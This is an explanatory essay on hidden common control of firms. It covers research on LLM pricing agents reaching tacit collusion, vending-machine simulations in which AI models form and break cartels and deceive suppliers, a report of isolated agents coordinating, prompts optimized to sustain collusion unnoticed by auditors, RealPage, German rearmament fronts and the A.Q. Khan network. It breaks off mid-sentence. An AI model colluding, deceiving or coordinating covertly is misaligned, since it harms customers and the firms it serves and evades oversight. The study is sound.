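Large language models (LLMs) don't need such long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two firms in a simulated market a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In each period, an agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

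The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 periods per run. In one prompt, they warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they pointed out that a firm that charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the warning about profitability led to much higher ones, with total profits close to a monopolist's.

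To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for mentions of a price war. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then reset the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with one of these sentences. The agent set higher prices than before, so planning to avoid a price war was at least part of the cause. They got similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

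High prices can also come from agents that don't react to each other. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price. If both firms charge $1.81 and one must drop to $1.63, a competitor that punishes the cut will lower its own price in the copy but not in the original. Even without collusion, a firm in this market that cares only about its current profit will lower its price by 29 to 44 per cent of its competitor's cut.

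Tran and Yu tested nine LLM pricing agents without further training, and only one, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched the cuts almost exactly on average, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Most of the other agents that charged high prices seemed to follow crude rules. For example, some agents changed how aggressively they priced when the researchers multiplied every price by ten, although nothing about the competition had changed.

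Tran and Yu also trained small models against different opponents. A model trained against a competitor that copied its prices learned to keep charging the monopoly price, but never learned to punish a rival for undercutting it. Two copies of this model earned as much as a cartel, even though either could have undercut the other without provoking a response. An investigator who saw only their prices and profits would wrongly infer that something was enforcing the high prices.

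More competitors usually make coordination harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with two patient LLM agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These results are somewhat reassuring about markets with hundreds of producers, but much less so about specialised parts that only two or three plants make.

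Coordination can affect output as well as prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents decided how much of several products to make and divided the market between them without being told to. In real factories, this could look like ordinary specialisation. Total capacity might not change, but customers would have fewer independent suppliers for each product.

### Cartels among simulated vending machines

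The agents in Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation can email each other, and some used this to propose price-fixing. In five competitive runs described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a cartel. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did. In other Andon Labs business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal but later considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

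The agents often broke their agreements. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to Inc. Russia. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched that price, and GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs of that test, but broke 11 truces, TechRepublic reports. A single controller running all the machines for joint profit would have had no reason to let them undercut each other.

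Newer models may behave differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three colluded, though all deceived suppliers. These results are weak evidence about real businesses because the three played only four competitive games, and models in earlier tests recognized that they were in a simulation.

### Landlords who shared pricing software

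RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that landlords' computer systems sent RealPage confidential lease data, and that RealPage based its recommendations to each landlord partly on competitors' data. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the department maintained that landlords opted into collusion by using the software, and that it did not need to prove they had communicated directly.

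Renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022 and early 2023. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords had used RealPage's pricing software to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. If so, the landlords together supplied a large part of each market, although no property register would have grouped their buildings together.

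In May 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department. RealPage agreed to stop using confidential data from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents but did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Willow Bridge, one of the landlords, accepted a stricter proposed judgment, under which even its own pricing software may not use non-public data from another company or another Willow Bridge property.

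The renters' case ended in October, when a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Some government claims remain. In September, a group of states told the North Carolina court that the federal deal did not end their own case against RealPage (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

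The settlements let landlords use the same software as their competitors but restrict the data it uses. That is a sensible remedy for secret information-sharing. However, the pricing agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices using only public prices and their own firm's results, so a ban on confidential data would not have stopped them.

### Acting in concert under competition and takeover law

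American competition law bans agreements that restrain trade. Two factories may legally charge the same price if each decides alone, even if each considers the other's likely reaction. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of an agreement, such as messages, or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting independently.

American courts disagree about how this applies to shared software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western states, rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by separately licensing the same pricing software. In summer 2026 the Third Circuit, in the east, revived a case against casino hotels in Atlantic City.

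European Union law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent a message telling the agencies using it that the system would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. The presumption would not apply if pricing software made such a change without telling the firms using it, because they would not know about it.

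Takeover law adds together the shares of people who cooperate to control a company. Under Britain's Takeover Code, anyone whose purchases bring their group to 30 per cent of a company's votes must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders. If the engineer and two friends secretly agree to take control of a listed motor company and buy 11 per cent each, the Code treats them as one group with 33 per cent, even if their agreement is only an informal understanding.

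In the United States, a group that acts together must disclose its combined holding once it exceeds 5 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. The same rule covers anyone with the power to vote other people's shares. A fund manager who votes the shares of five clients who each own 2 per cent has to count all 10 per cent.

That part of the rule might apply if five shareholders handed their votes to one AI voting service, because the company running it could count as the holder of the voting power. If each shareholder instead ran a separate copy of a freely available model, no company would hold the combined votes. The copies might still vote the same way every time without any agreement among the shareholders.

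### One model in many firms

Suppose 200 motor factories each use a copy of the same AI model. When copper prices rise, the copies read the same news and may all decide to cut production. The copies don't message each other, so a search of the factories' emails would find no sign of coordination. Copies may also communicate without their owners intending it. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with each other.

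Anyone who can change the model or its standard instructions could alter production at all 200 factories without owning a share in any of them. That might be the developer, the company that sells the factory software, an employee with the right password or a hacker. A small change could be enough, since a few lines of the prompt made a large difference to prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

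The new instructions might not look suspicious. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) tested prompts that were automatically revised to increase profit. The revised prompts made tacit collusion more stable, and the collusion carried over to markets the agents had not seen before. The prompts did this through advice that an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary commercial guidance, such as keeping discounts steady relative to competitors and avoiding identical prices.

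This kind of control is weaker than ownership. A factory's owner can switch to another supplier, add instructions or overrule the AI, and a developer usually can't alter copies of an open model that customers have already downloaded. But someone who gains the power to change a widely used model can wait before using that power. Until then, the factories behave as they otherwise would, so monitoring their behaviour gives no warning.

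Firms may be less likely to collude if they use different models. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that LLM agents could not sustain high prices against Q-learning programs over 1,000 periods, apparently because the programs could not interpret the LLMs' pricing patterns. But Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two firms used different pricing agents. Using different models would protect more reliably against one person changing all of them, since that person would need access to each one.

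Outsiders may not know which firms share a model. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice to companies not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs might treat publication as a way to communicate or tacitly collude with competitors. Following this advice may make sense for a firm worried about lawsuits, but it also makes shared software harder to find.

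### Finding 100 firms among a million

Suppose that 100 of a country's 1,000,000 firms share a hidden controller. An agency develops a test for unusually similar timing in firms' orders and price changes. It catches 90 per cent of the controlled firms and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

The test finds 90 of the 100 controlled firms. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, or 9,999 firms. That gives the agency a list of about 10,090 firms, fewer than one in a hundred of which are under the hidden controller. If one investigator needs a day to check each firm, the whole list would take that person about 46 years at 220 working days a year.

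A second test would shorten the list. Suppose the agency uses bank records to see whether the flagged firms receive money from a common source, and this test has the same error rates as the first. It would keep 81 of the 90 controlled firms and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The agency would then have about 181 firms to check, nearly half of which are controlled.

This calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Firms that share pricing software may also share a lender, because the software vendor and the lender serve the same industry. If the bank test wrongly keeps 20 per cent of the innocent firms on the list instead of 1 per cent, about 2,000 remain alongside the 81 real cases, and only about one flagged firm in 26 is under the controller. Additional evidence is more useful when it doesn't depend on things ordinary competitors share.

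Evidence about software can help explain the false alarms. If many flagged factories stop ordering during an outage at one AI provider, they probably share that provider. Investigators could then compare them with the provider's other customers. If all the customers behave alike, the software alone may explain their behavior. If a small group does something that the others don't, its instructions are worth examining.

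A firm's response to a profitable opportunity can also help show whether it is independent. Suppose a buyer offers one of the flagged factories a large order that would take business from another. An independent factory with spare capacity would normally accept. One refusal could have many innocent explanations, but repeated refusals that protect the same group of firms would be harder to explain.

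Investigators with legal powers could obtain copies of the firms' AI agents and run them in a simulated market, as Tran and Yu did. They could then force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others punish it. This test would help distinguish tacit coordination from fixed habits, but would not identify a person who could later change the agents' instructions.

To identify that person, investigators would need the access records, which show who pays for the AI accounts, who can edit the instructions and when they last did so. If the same outside account had changed the instructions at 90 supposedly unrelated firms on the same night, that would be strong evidence of common control, though investigators would still have to rule out a routine update by a software supplier.

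## German rearmament through foreign companies, 1919 to 1935

An investigator who suspects that several firms share a controller usually has to go to court for their records. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles gave Allied inspectors much stronger powers over Germany. They could go anywhere in the country and demand any document they thought they needed. German officers and industrialists responded partly by moving forbidden work into companies abroad.

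### What the inspectors could count

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having military aircraft, tanks, submarines, chemical weapons and most heavy artillery. Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for land, sea and air, enforced these terms. The treaty text, reprinted with official notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, set out each commission's duties in detail. The military commission learned the location of every arms factory and munitions depot and took delivery of surplus weapons. The naval commission supervised the scrapping of warships in the shipyards and could demand the designs of those Germany kept. The air commission inventoried aircraft and inspected the plants that built them. Germany paid about 29 million gold marks for the commissions' work.

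The inspectors had no powers outside German territory and supervised only the parts of the treaty that had a deadline, such as the surrender of existing submarines. The ban on new submarines was permanent, but the naval commission closed on 30 September 1924. The last air inspectors left in August 1926 and the military commission left in January 1927. After that, the League of Nations could order an investigation but never did.

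Even inside Germany, inspectors' counts were imperfect. In 1940 the head of the arms maker Krupp boasted in the company magazine that "even the Allied snoop commissioners were duped", according to a Nuremberg trial document on PHDN, a French history website. He had every reason to exaggerate by then, and the navy's list of its treaty breaches, dated September 1933, is more reliable. It includes 3,675 mines where the Allies had allowed 1,565, as a defence lawyer conceded, according to a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project. The lawyer called such breaches small matters, and this one probably was, but no inspector had counted the navy's mines for nine years.

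The table shows who owned, directed and paid for the main companies. Two of them were in Germany, but they also helped to hide the rearmament programme.

| Company | Legal owner | Who directed it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IvS, a submarine design office in The Hague | Three German shipyards | The shipyards and the German navy | The navy's secret fund and foreign customers |
| Bofors, a Swedish arms maker | Swedish shareholders, with about a third held for Krupp | Swedish managers, with some influence from Krupp | Bofors's own customers |
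| Junkers aircraft works at Fili, near Moscow | The Soviet state, which let Junkers run it | Junkers, under Soviet supervision | The German army's secret funds, Junkers and Soviet orders |
| Casper, an aircraft maker in Germany | The navy's secret fund | Captain Walter Lohmann | The same fund |
| MEFO, a shell company in Berlin | Four German industrial firms | The Defence Ministry and the central bank | The central bank, with a government guarantee |

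### A submarine office in The Hague

The shipyards AG Vulcan, AG Weser and Krupp's Germaniawerft founded Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS, Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding") in July 1922. Its technical director, Hans Techel, had previously run submarine design at Germaniawerft. Legal difficulties with the Dutch government kept the staff in Kiel until 1925, so the naval inspectors had already left Germany by the time IvS opened its office in The Hague. The navy subsidised IvS and kept in touch with it through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz, according to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*.

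IvS had real customers. A Rotterdam yard built two submarines for Turkey to IvS designs based on a German boat from the war. IvS also designed a more advanced, medium-sized submarine for Spain. In 1926 Lohmann, the officer who ran the German navy's secret fund, arranged its construction at Cádiz with Wilhelm Canaris, who later ran German military intelligence. The submarine's new torpedo tubes fired without the large air bubble that usually gave away a boat's position. Spain lost interest after it was built, and Turkey bought it in 1935. By then the German navy had used it as the prototype for its own Type I.

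The work in Finland was even more useful. A yard in Turku built three submarines for the Finnish navy from IvS designs, and German designers later drew on them for the Type VII, the most common German submarine of the Second World War. The yard then built the *Vesikko*, a coastal submarine of about 250 tons, launched in May 1933. It was the prototype for the Type II, the first submarine that Germany built for itself after the treaty. The contracts let IvS employees help select and train crews and take part in sea trials. Many of these employees had served in the German navy, and the work gave them practical experience that they could not legally have gained in Germany.

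Each of these boats went to a country that was allowed to own it. An inspector counting Germany's submarines in 1930 would have correctly found none, but the count would not have included the designs or the trained engineers.

### Krupp's shares in Bofors

The Swedish company Saab, which later acquired much of Bofors, says in its history *Artillery pieces and combat vehicles* that Bofors offered to take over the foreign gun orders Krupp could no longer fill. Krupp supplied patents and designs, and its engineers worked in Sweden. A dummy company held about a third of Bofors's shares for Krupp. Germany's 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which became notorious for destroying tanks, is usually traced to a Krupp team at Bofors around 1930.

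Krupp's third of the shares in Bofors exceeds the 25 per cent threshold that many modern ownership registers use, but the other shareholders could together have outvoted it. Bofors kept its own managers and sold guns to many countries. Krupp mainly wanted somewhere for its engineers to keep designing artillery, so it didn't need to run the company. An official investigating who controlled Bofors might reasonably have concluded that Swedes did, and missed the design work that made the arrangement valuable to Germany.

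In 1935 Sweden's foreign minister, Rickard Sandler, got a law passed to end foreign control of Swedish industry through dummy companies. Krupp sold its shares to a group led by the Swedish businessman Axel Wenner-Gren just before the law passed, according to Time's *World War*. Junkers also had to give up a Swedish affiliate. But by then Germany was rearming openly, and Krupp could make guns at home.

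### The aircraft works near Moscow

The German army turned for help to the Soviet Union, which was equally hostile to the post-war settlement. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, wanted German firms to move banned production there. The historian Ian Johnson explains in *Sowing the Wind* (War on the Rocks) that Soviet leaders wanted German technology and training, so Lenin personally supervised concessions that allowed German companies to take over and modernise Soviet factories.

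Junkers signed a contract in December 1922 to make aircraft at Fili, a suburb of Moscow. The German army subsidised the work with funds it hid from its own government. It passed the money through the Gesellschaft zur Förderung gewerblicher Unternehmungen (GEFU), or "company for the promotion of commercial enterprises", which had offices in Berlin and Moscow. Production began in August 1923, and the works built 120 J 21 reconnaissance aircraft for the Soviet air force.

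Seeckt hoped that such factories would supply Germany in a war with France. Fili became one of the most productive aircraft plants in the Soviet Union, but it lost a lot of money and disappointed both partners. Because it was on Soviet soil, Germany could have used its output in a war only if Moscow agreed. Someone who had traced the subsidies and counted Fili as German aircraft capacity would have overestimated Germany's strength.

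Most of the army's other factory ventures also failed. The army learned far more at four secret bases, none of them companies, that it ran with the Red Army from the mid-1920s until 1933. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers lived at the air base in Lipetsk over the years, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes there for testing. Engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested tanks at Kazan. The other two bases worked on chemical weapons.

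### Captain Lohmann's businesses

Lohmann ran the navy's transport division, and in early 1923 his superiors put him in charge of the navy's secret fund as well. At least $25 million came from selling warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Nearly $5 million more came from other sources and from emergency money that parliament had voted during the French occupation of the Ruhr. Lohmann himself chose the only auditor, who could check the books but not question what the money was for.

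In March 1925 Lohmann bought control of a private bank, the Berliner Bankverein, and used it to pass money to his projects. Some of these projects served the navy well. He subsidised the aircraft makers Heinkel, Dornier and Rohrbach, and in 1926 he bought Casper to test "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. A flying service called Severa trained a dozen young naval officers a year.

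As the money ran low, Lohmann tried to earn more through business. He financed a company that planned to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, and another that tried to make motor fuel from potatoes. The Berliner Bacon Company was supposed to take the British bacon market from the Danes, and Lohmann thought its fast refrigerated ships could carry troops in a war. The company was bankrupt by mid-1927.

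Lohmann's dealings with the Phoebus Film Company caused his downfall. He wanted it to make patriotic films and hoped to use its foreign offices for spying. He also got a friend, Else Ektimov, a salaried job there that involved no work. Phoebus had capital of about $1 million, and Lohmann gave it more than $2.5 million in five grants and loans. He told his superiors about only one of these, and he guaranteed two of the loans by signing in the name of the German state.

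The navy owned the money behind the film company Phoebus, but Captain Lohmann had *de facto direction*, and his aims mixed rearmament, politics, profit and friendship. Even the navy's commander did not know about some of his projects. An investigator who traced the money would have reached the navy and might have wrongly concluded that it was directing Phoebus for some military purpose.

### MEFO, a shell company that paid for weapons

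After Hitler came to power in January 1933, his government had to pay for much larger rearmament while hiding the cost. In May 1933 the central bank, the Reichsbank, set up a shell company called Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (MEFO), or "metallurgical research company", which did no research. Krupp, Siemens, Rheinmetall and Gutehoffnungshütte owned it, but the Defence Ministry and the Reichsbank each appointed one of its two directors. Accounts differ on whether its capital was 250,000 or 1 million Reichsmarks, perhaps because four owners paying 250,000 each would make 1 million.

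Suppose Krupp delivered guns worth 1 million Reichsmarks. The payment then went through these steps:

1. Krupp wrote a bill ordering MEFO to pay 1 million in six months, and MEFO accepted it.
2. Krupp sold the bill to its own bank at once for slightly less than its face value. At an interest rate of 4 per cent a year, the bank would pay 980,000.
3. The bank could keep the bill as an investment. In the last three months before payment was due, it could instead sell the bill to the Reichsbank, which could create new money to buy it.
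4. MEFO had almost no money to pay with, so the holder extended the bill by three months at a time, for up to about five years.

Suppliers and banks accepted the bills because the government guaranteed them. By the time it stopped issuing them in 1938, the total had reached about 12 billion Reichsmarks, at least 12,000 times MEFO's capital. None of this debt appeared in the published budget or the official national debt. On the Reichsbank's books the bills looked like ordinary bills between companies.

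Credits meant for creating jobs were another hidden source of money for the navy. They greatly increased its special budget after 1933, according to *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (Schuessler, 1937), a secret history that the naval command printed for its own use.

MEFO hid how much Germany was spending on arms by hiding that the state owed the money. A foreign banker who knew that the state was behind MEFO, and who could see how many bills were in circulation, could have estimated how fast Germany was rearming. An analyst had to identify who controlled MEFO before using its bills to measure rearmament.

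### What outsiders learned and what they did

The first major exposure came from a partner in the army's Soviet programme, the owner of Junkers, who leaked details to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament, after his losses at Fili. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* ran the story under a headline that began "Cargoes of Munitions from Russia to Germany!" On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, described the secret dealings in the Reichstag. The government lost a vote of no confidence the next day.

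Little changed as a result. Wilhelm Marx was chancellor again within weeks, and Otto Gessler remained defence minister. In 1927 the air base at Lipetsk expanded greatly.

The Allies had even less excuse for ignorance. On 12 December, nine days after the *Guardian*'s headline, they signed the protocol under which the military commission would leave Germany. The commission concluded in its final report, in January 1927, that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming", and withdrew on the 31st of that month. The Allies could respond to evidence when they chose to. Two years earlier, they had refused to end their occupation of the Cologne area on schedule because inspectors had found breaches.

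The second exposure began with the bad finances of Phoebus, a film company. A former director told Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, about Lohmann's loans, and Wenkel published the story on 8 and 9 August 1927. He believed the navy was trying to help the political right. He also mentioned Lohmann's link to the Berliner Bankverein, which could have led to most of the other projects if anyone had pursued it.

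The cabinet pressured the newspaper, which dropped the story, and asked party leaders to keep quiet. It forced Lohmann to retire but did not court-martial him, because a trial might have revealed the treaty violations. Gessler and the naval commander, Hans Zenker, resigned. The cabinet also created a commission to supervise all secret military projects. The navy's hidden spending tripled under the commission's supervision, from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

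In the Reichstag debate on the affair, only Ernst Schneller, a young Communist, said that Lohmann had violated the treaty. He correctly linked Lohmann to submarine production in Spain, but he added that Germany's former enemies were helping with the work in order to attack the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone took him seriously. The French news agency Havas carried his charges without comment. The CIA study found no sign in German Foreign Ministry records that the British or French embassies had raised the matter. According to the study, it is more likely that London and Paris ignored the affair than that their intelligence services missed it.

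More came out in 1929, when the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article about secret military aviation, including Severa's work. A German court sent the weekly's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison for it. In June 1930 a New Zealand newspaper, preserved by Papers Past, reported that the navy had given Lohmann commercial duties because a businessman could enter countries that were closed to German officers.

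### How much warning there was

When Germany commissioned its first new submarine, U-1, on 29 June 1935, IvS had existed for nearly 13 years. Dutch newspapers had reported the Turkish submarines eight years earlier, in June 1927, but their readers would have seen an ordinary export order. Schneller's speech came in 1928, about seven years before U-1 and a year before the Cádiz yard started building the submarine he discussed. Intelligence services may have known earlier.

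Counting submarines would have given much less warning, because the German navy had none until U-1 entered service. Inspectors in Kiel might have found the parts that the navy was secretly collecting there, or noticed the submarine school it opened in 1933, but that would have given about two years' warning at best. Knowing who was behind a small design office would therefore have given at least five more years of warning about submarines than counting boats or parts.

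Britain made no use of those years. On 18 June 1935 it signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a submarine fleet with up to 45 per cent of the tonnage of Britain's, and the German submarine U-1 entered service eleven days later.

Johnson blames a lack of political will for the Allies' failure to stop German rearmament. American leaders were indifferent, the British tended to sympathise with Germany in the 1920s, and France would not act alone. In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, Johnson adds that the victors could not cooperate with each other. Britain and France were close to signing an alliance in 1922, but it collapsed when the French prime minister resigned. British planners were soon preparing, reluctantly, for a possible war against France.

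This explanation fits the dates better than ignorance does, since the Allies withdrew their inspectors just as the evidence became public. But hidden control probably made it easier for the Allies to do nothing, because each scandal looked like a separate embarrassment, such as a film company or a failed aircraft works. If the public had known that one officer and one bank were behind the submarine office, the aircraft maker and the bacon company, the Allies would have found it harder to dismiss the affair as a joke.

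Western ignorance of German capacity mattered more in the later 1930s. According to Johnson in War on the Rocks, Western leaders vastly underestimated the German military's technical abilities during the crises of those years. But British officials overestimated Germany's bomber force in 1938.

A correct list of controllers would not have shown how the danger changed, either. A German naval history reproduced by PHDN, whose contents list was read out at Nuremberg, describes the navy as arming "behind the back" of the government in the early 1920s. From 1928 the navy had the government's tacit approval, and in 1933 Hitler's government took over the programme itself. IvS stayed in the same office throughout, backed by the same navy, while the aims of the people who commanded the navy became far more dangerous.

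### What the foreign ventures added

Johnson argues that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without the technical results of Germany's cooperation with the Soviet Union. The argument is strongest for tanks and aircraft, because German firms could begin mass production from prototypes they had already tested in secret. The army also saved money by developing only a few prototypes at a time.

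The submarine program allows a rough estimate of the time saved. The *Vesikko* took about three and a half years from its order in October 1930 to its commissioning in April 1934. If Germany had started a similar project only when Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935, and worked at the same pace, its first boat would have been ready in autumn 1938, more than three years after U-1. A government in a hurry could probably have built one faster.

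The foreign companies did not supply Germany with many weapons, however. Fili's aircraft went to the Soviet air force, and the submarines built abroad went to Turkey and Finland. Germany built its own submarine fleet at home and still had only 57 submarines when the war began in September 1939. Lohmann's entire fund was also small, about 125 million Reichsmarks at the exchange rate of the time, or roughly one-hundredth of what the government later spent through MEFO.

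## The A.Q. Khan network's front companies

In the mid-1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Netherlands, took home designs for machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs to make material for nuclear weapons. Khan and his suppliers later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through companies on several continents. The sale to Libya is the best documented because Libya handed over the equipment and told inspectors what it had paid.

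### Why a single order looks harmless

Mined uranium contains very little of the form that can power a bomb. Centrifuges increase that share, a process called enrichment, by spinning uranium gas very fast. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them, and each has about a hundred different precision components. Many of these are casings, tubes, rings and flanges much like those in oil-drilling and water-treatment equipment. If a buyer orders the components from several workshops, no workshop sees enough of the machine to recognise it.

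Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which together have about a million components. Albright and Hinderstein (2005) estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the finished plant could have made enough material for roughly ten weapons a year. Experts cited by the Los Angeles Times (2008) put the requirement at about 3,000 centrifuges for one weapon a year. At that rate the plant could have supplied only about three, though the experts may have been thinking of a simpler centrifuge. An analyst who knew the exact number of machines could therefore still have misjudged the threat by a factor of three.

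### Who was involved

The table covers the part of Libya's order that went to Malaysia. Most of it comes from a report that Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) released on 20 February 2004. The report relies heavily on what B.S.A. Tahir, the network's main organiser in Dubai, told the police.

| Person or company | Base | Reported part in the order |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Agreed the sale with Libya and supplied the technology |
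| B.S.A. Tahir, head of the SMB Group | Dubai | Placed the order in Malaysia and arranged transport to Libya |
| Friedrich Tinner, an engineer | Switzerland | Found parts in Europe and helped buy machines for the Malaysian factory |
| Urs Tinner, his son | Malaysia | Oversaw production |
| Marco Tinner, another son, owner of Traco | Switzerland | Supplied machines through Traco |
| Peter Griffin, linked to Gulf Technical Industries | France and Dubai | Planned a workshop in Libya for making more parts |
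| Aryash Trading Company | Dubai | Received the finished parts |
| Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Malaysia | Made the parts |

Griffin's son denied that he or his father had done anything illegal. A Swiss court convicted all three Tinners in 2012 under a plea agreement. Malaysia detained Tahir in 2004 and released him four years later without a trial.

The Dubai trading companies come closest to being front companies, since SCOPE's paperwork listed them as the customers when the real customer was Libya. SCOPE was a working factory that, by its own account, did not know who it was really supplying. The police described the network as loose, with no rigid hierarchy or single head. That may be true, but Tahir, their main witness, had an interest in making it look loosely organised.

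### From Libya to a factory in Malaysia

Libyan officials met Khan and Tahir in Istanbul in 1997, and later in Casablanca and Dubai. In September 2000 Libya received two sample centrifuges of the advanced type. It then ordered 5,000 and later doubled the order, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

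Tahir first considered making some of the components in Turkey. In 2001 he took the work to Scomi, a Malaysian oil-services company, and told it that a customer in Dubai needed parts for the petroleum and gas industry. Scomi set up SCOPE specifically for this order, according to Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark*. The police valued the contract at 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time. SCOPE's factory in Shah Alam had about 30 permanent staff.

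Urs Tinner joined SCOPE as a technical consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation. He had the factory buy 300 tonnes of aluminium, which was not on any control list, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. Whenever the factory finished a component, he took back the drawings and deleted the copies on its computers, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

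SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to Aryash Trading in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. A delivery note from August 2002 named Gulf Technical Industries as the recipient, but Urs Tinner had the goods sent to a third Dubai company. The police found no document showing that SCOPE itself had exported anything to Libya. Tahir arranged the onward shipment from Dubai.

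Part of this output was on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, when Italian authorities searched it in October 2003. The police list nine kinds of part from the cargo, totaling 25,442 pieces. The parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which identified the manufacturer even though the destination had been carefully hidden.

SCOPE told The Star that it had made the parts to the drawings it received (*Scope parts were ordered for oil and gas work*, 2004). The police accepted this, but the prime minister's son, Kamaluddin Abdullah, was a major shareholder in Scomi, and the opposition politician Lim Kit Siang called for an all-party inquiry to make the finding credible. Albright and Hinderstein, who had no such ties, also thought that SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the parts' purpose. Urs Tinner's precautions with the drawings support this view, since he would have had less reason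 to keep them from people who already knew what they were for.

An investigator who checked SCOPE's owners would have found a listed company, Scomi, and a politician's son. The investigator might also have found Tahir, who had acquired a stake in Scomi through his Malaysian wife, but it is not unusual for a businessman to own shares in his supplier. Tahir directed the work through an order and a consultant, and the investigator would have had to follow the goods beyond Dubai to discover the link to Libya.

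### How governments found the network

Dutch authorities had strong signs that Khan was a risk before he left the Netherlands in December 1975 but did not intervene, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. A Dutch court sentenced him to four years in prison in his absence in 1983. The sentence was annulled in 1985 because it was unclear whether he had received the summons, WISE International reports. Former Dutch prime minister Ruud Lubbers claimed that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan in 1975 and again in 1986, so it could learn more about his activities (Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005)). The US State Department would not discuss events "long in the past", according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

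Khan was buying for Pakistan in these years, but he had also begun to sell, which governments were slower to notice. By the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges. In the mid-1990s, UN inspectors discovered that Khan had offered Iraq centrifuges and a bomb design in 1990. The Iraqis had suspected an American trap and asked for a sample first.

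By early 2000, intelligence had revealed that Khan was at the centre of an international network, according to Britain's Iraq Inquiry. That April, British analysts linked him to enrichment equipment going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By March 2002, they knew he was running the business through associates in Dubai and that it had production facilities in Malaysia. SCOPE sent its first shipment to Aryash Trading nine months later.

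Spies inside the network provided the information. A 2011 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, which cites confidential documents, alleges that the CIA paid the Tinners huge sums and broke Swiss law by recruiting them on Swiss soil.

Events then moved quickly. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, gives the sequence:

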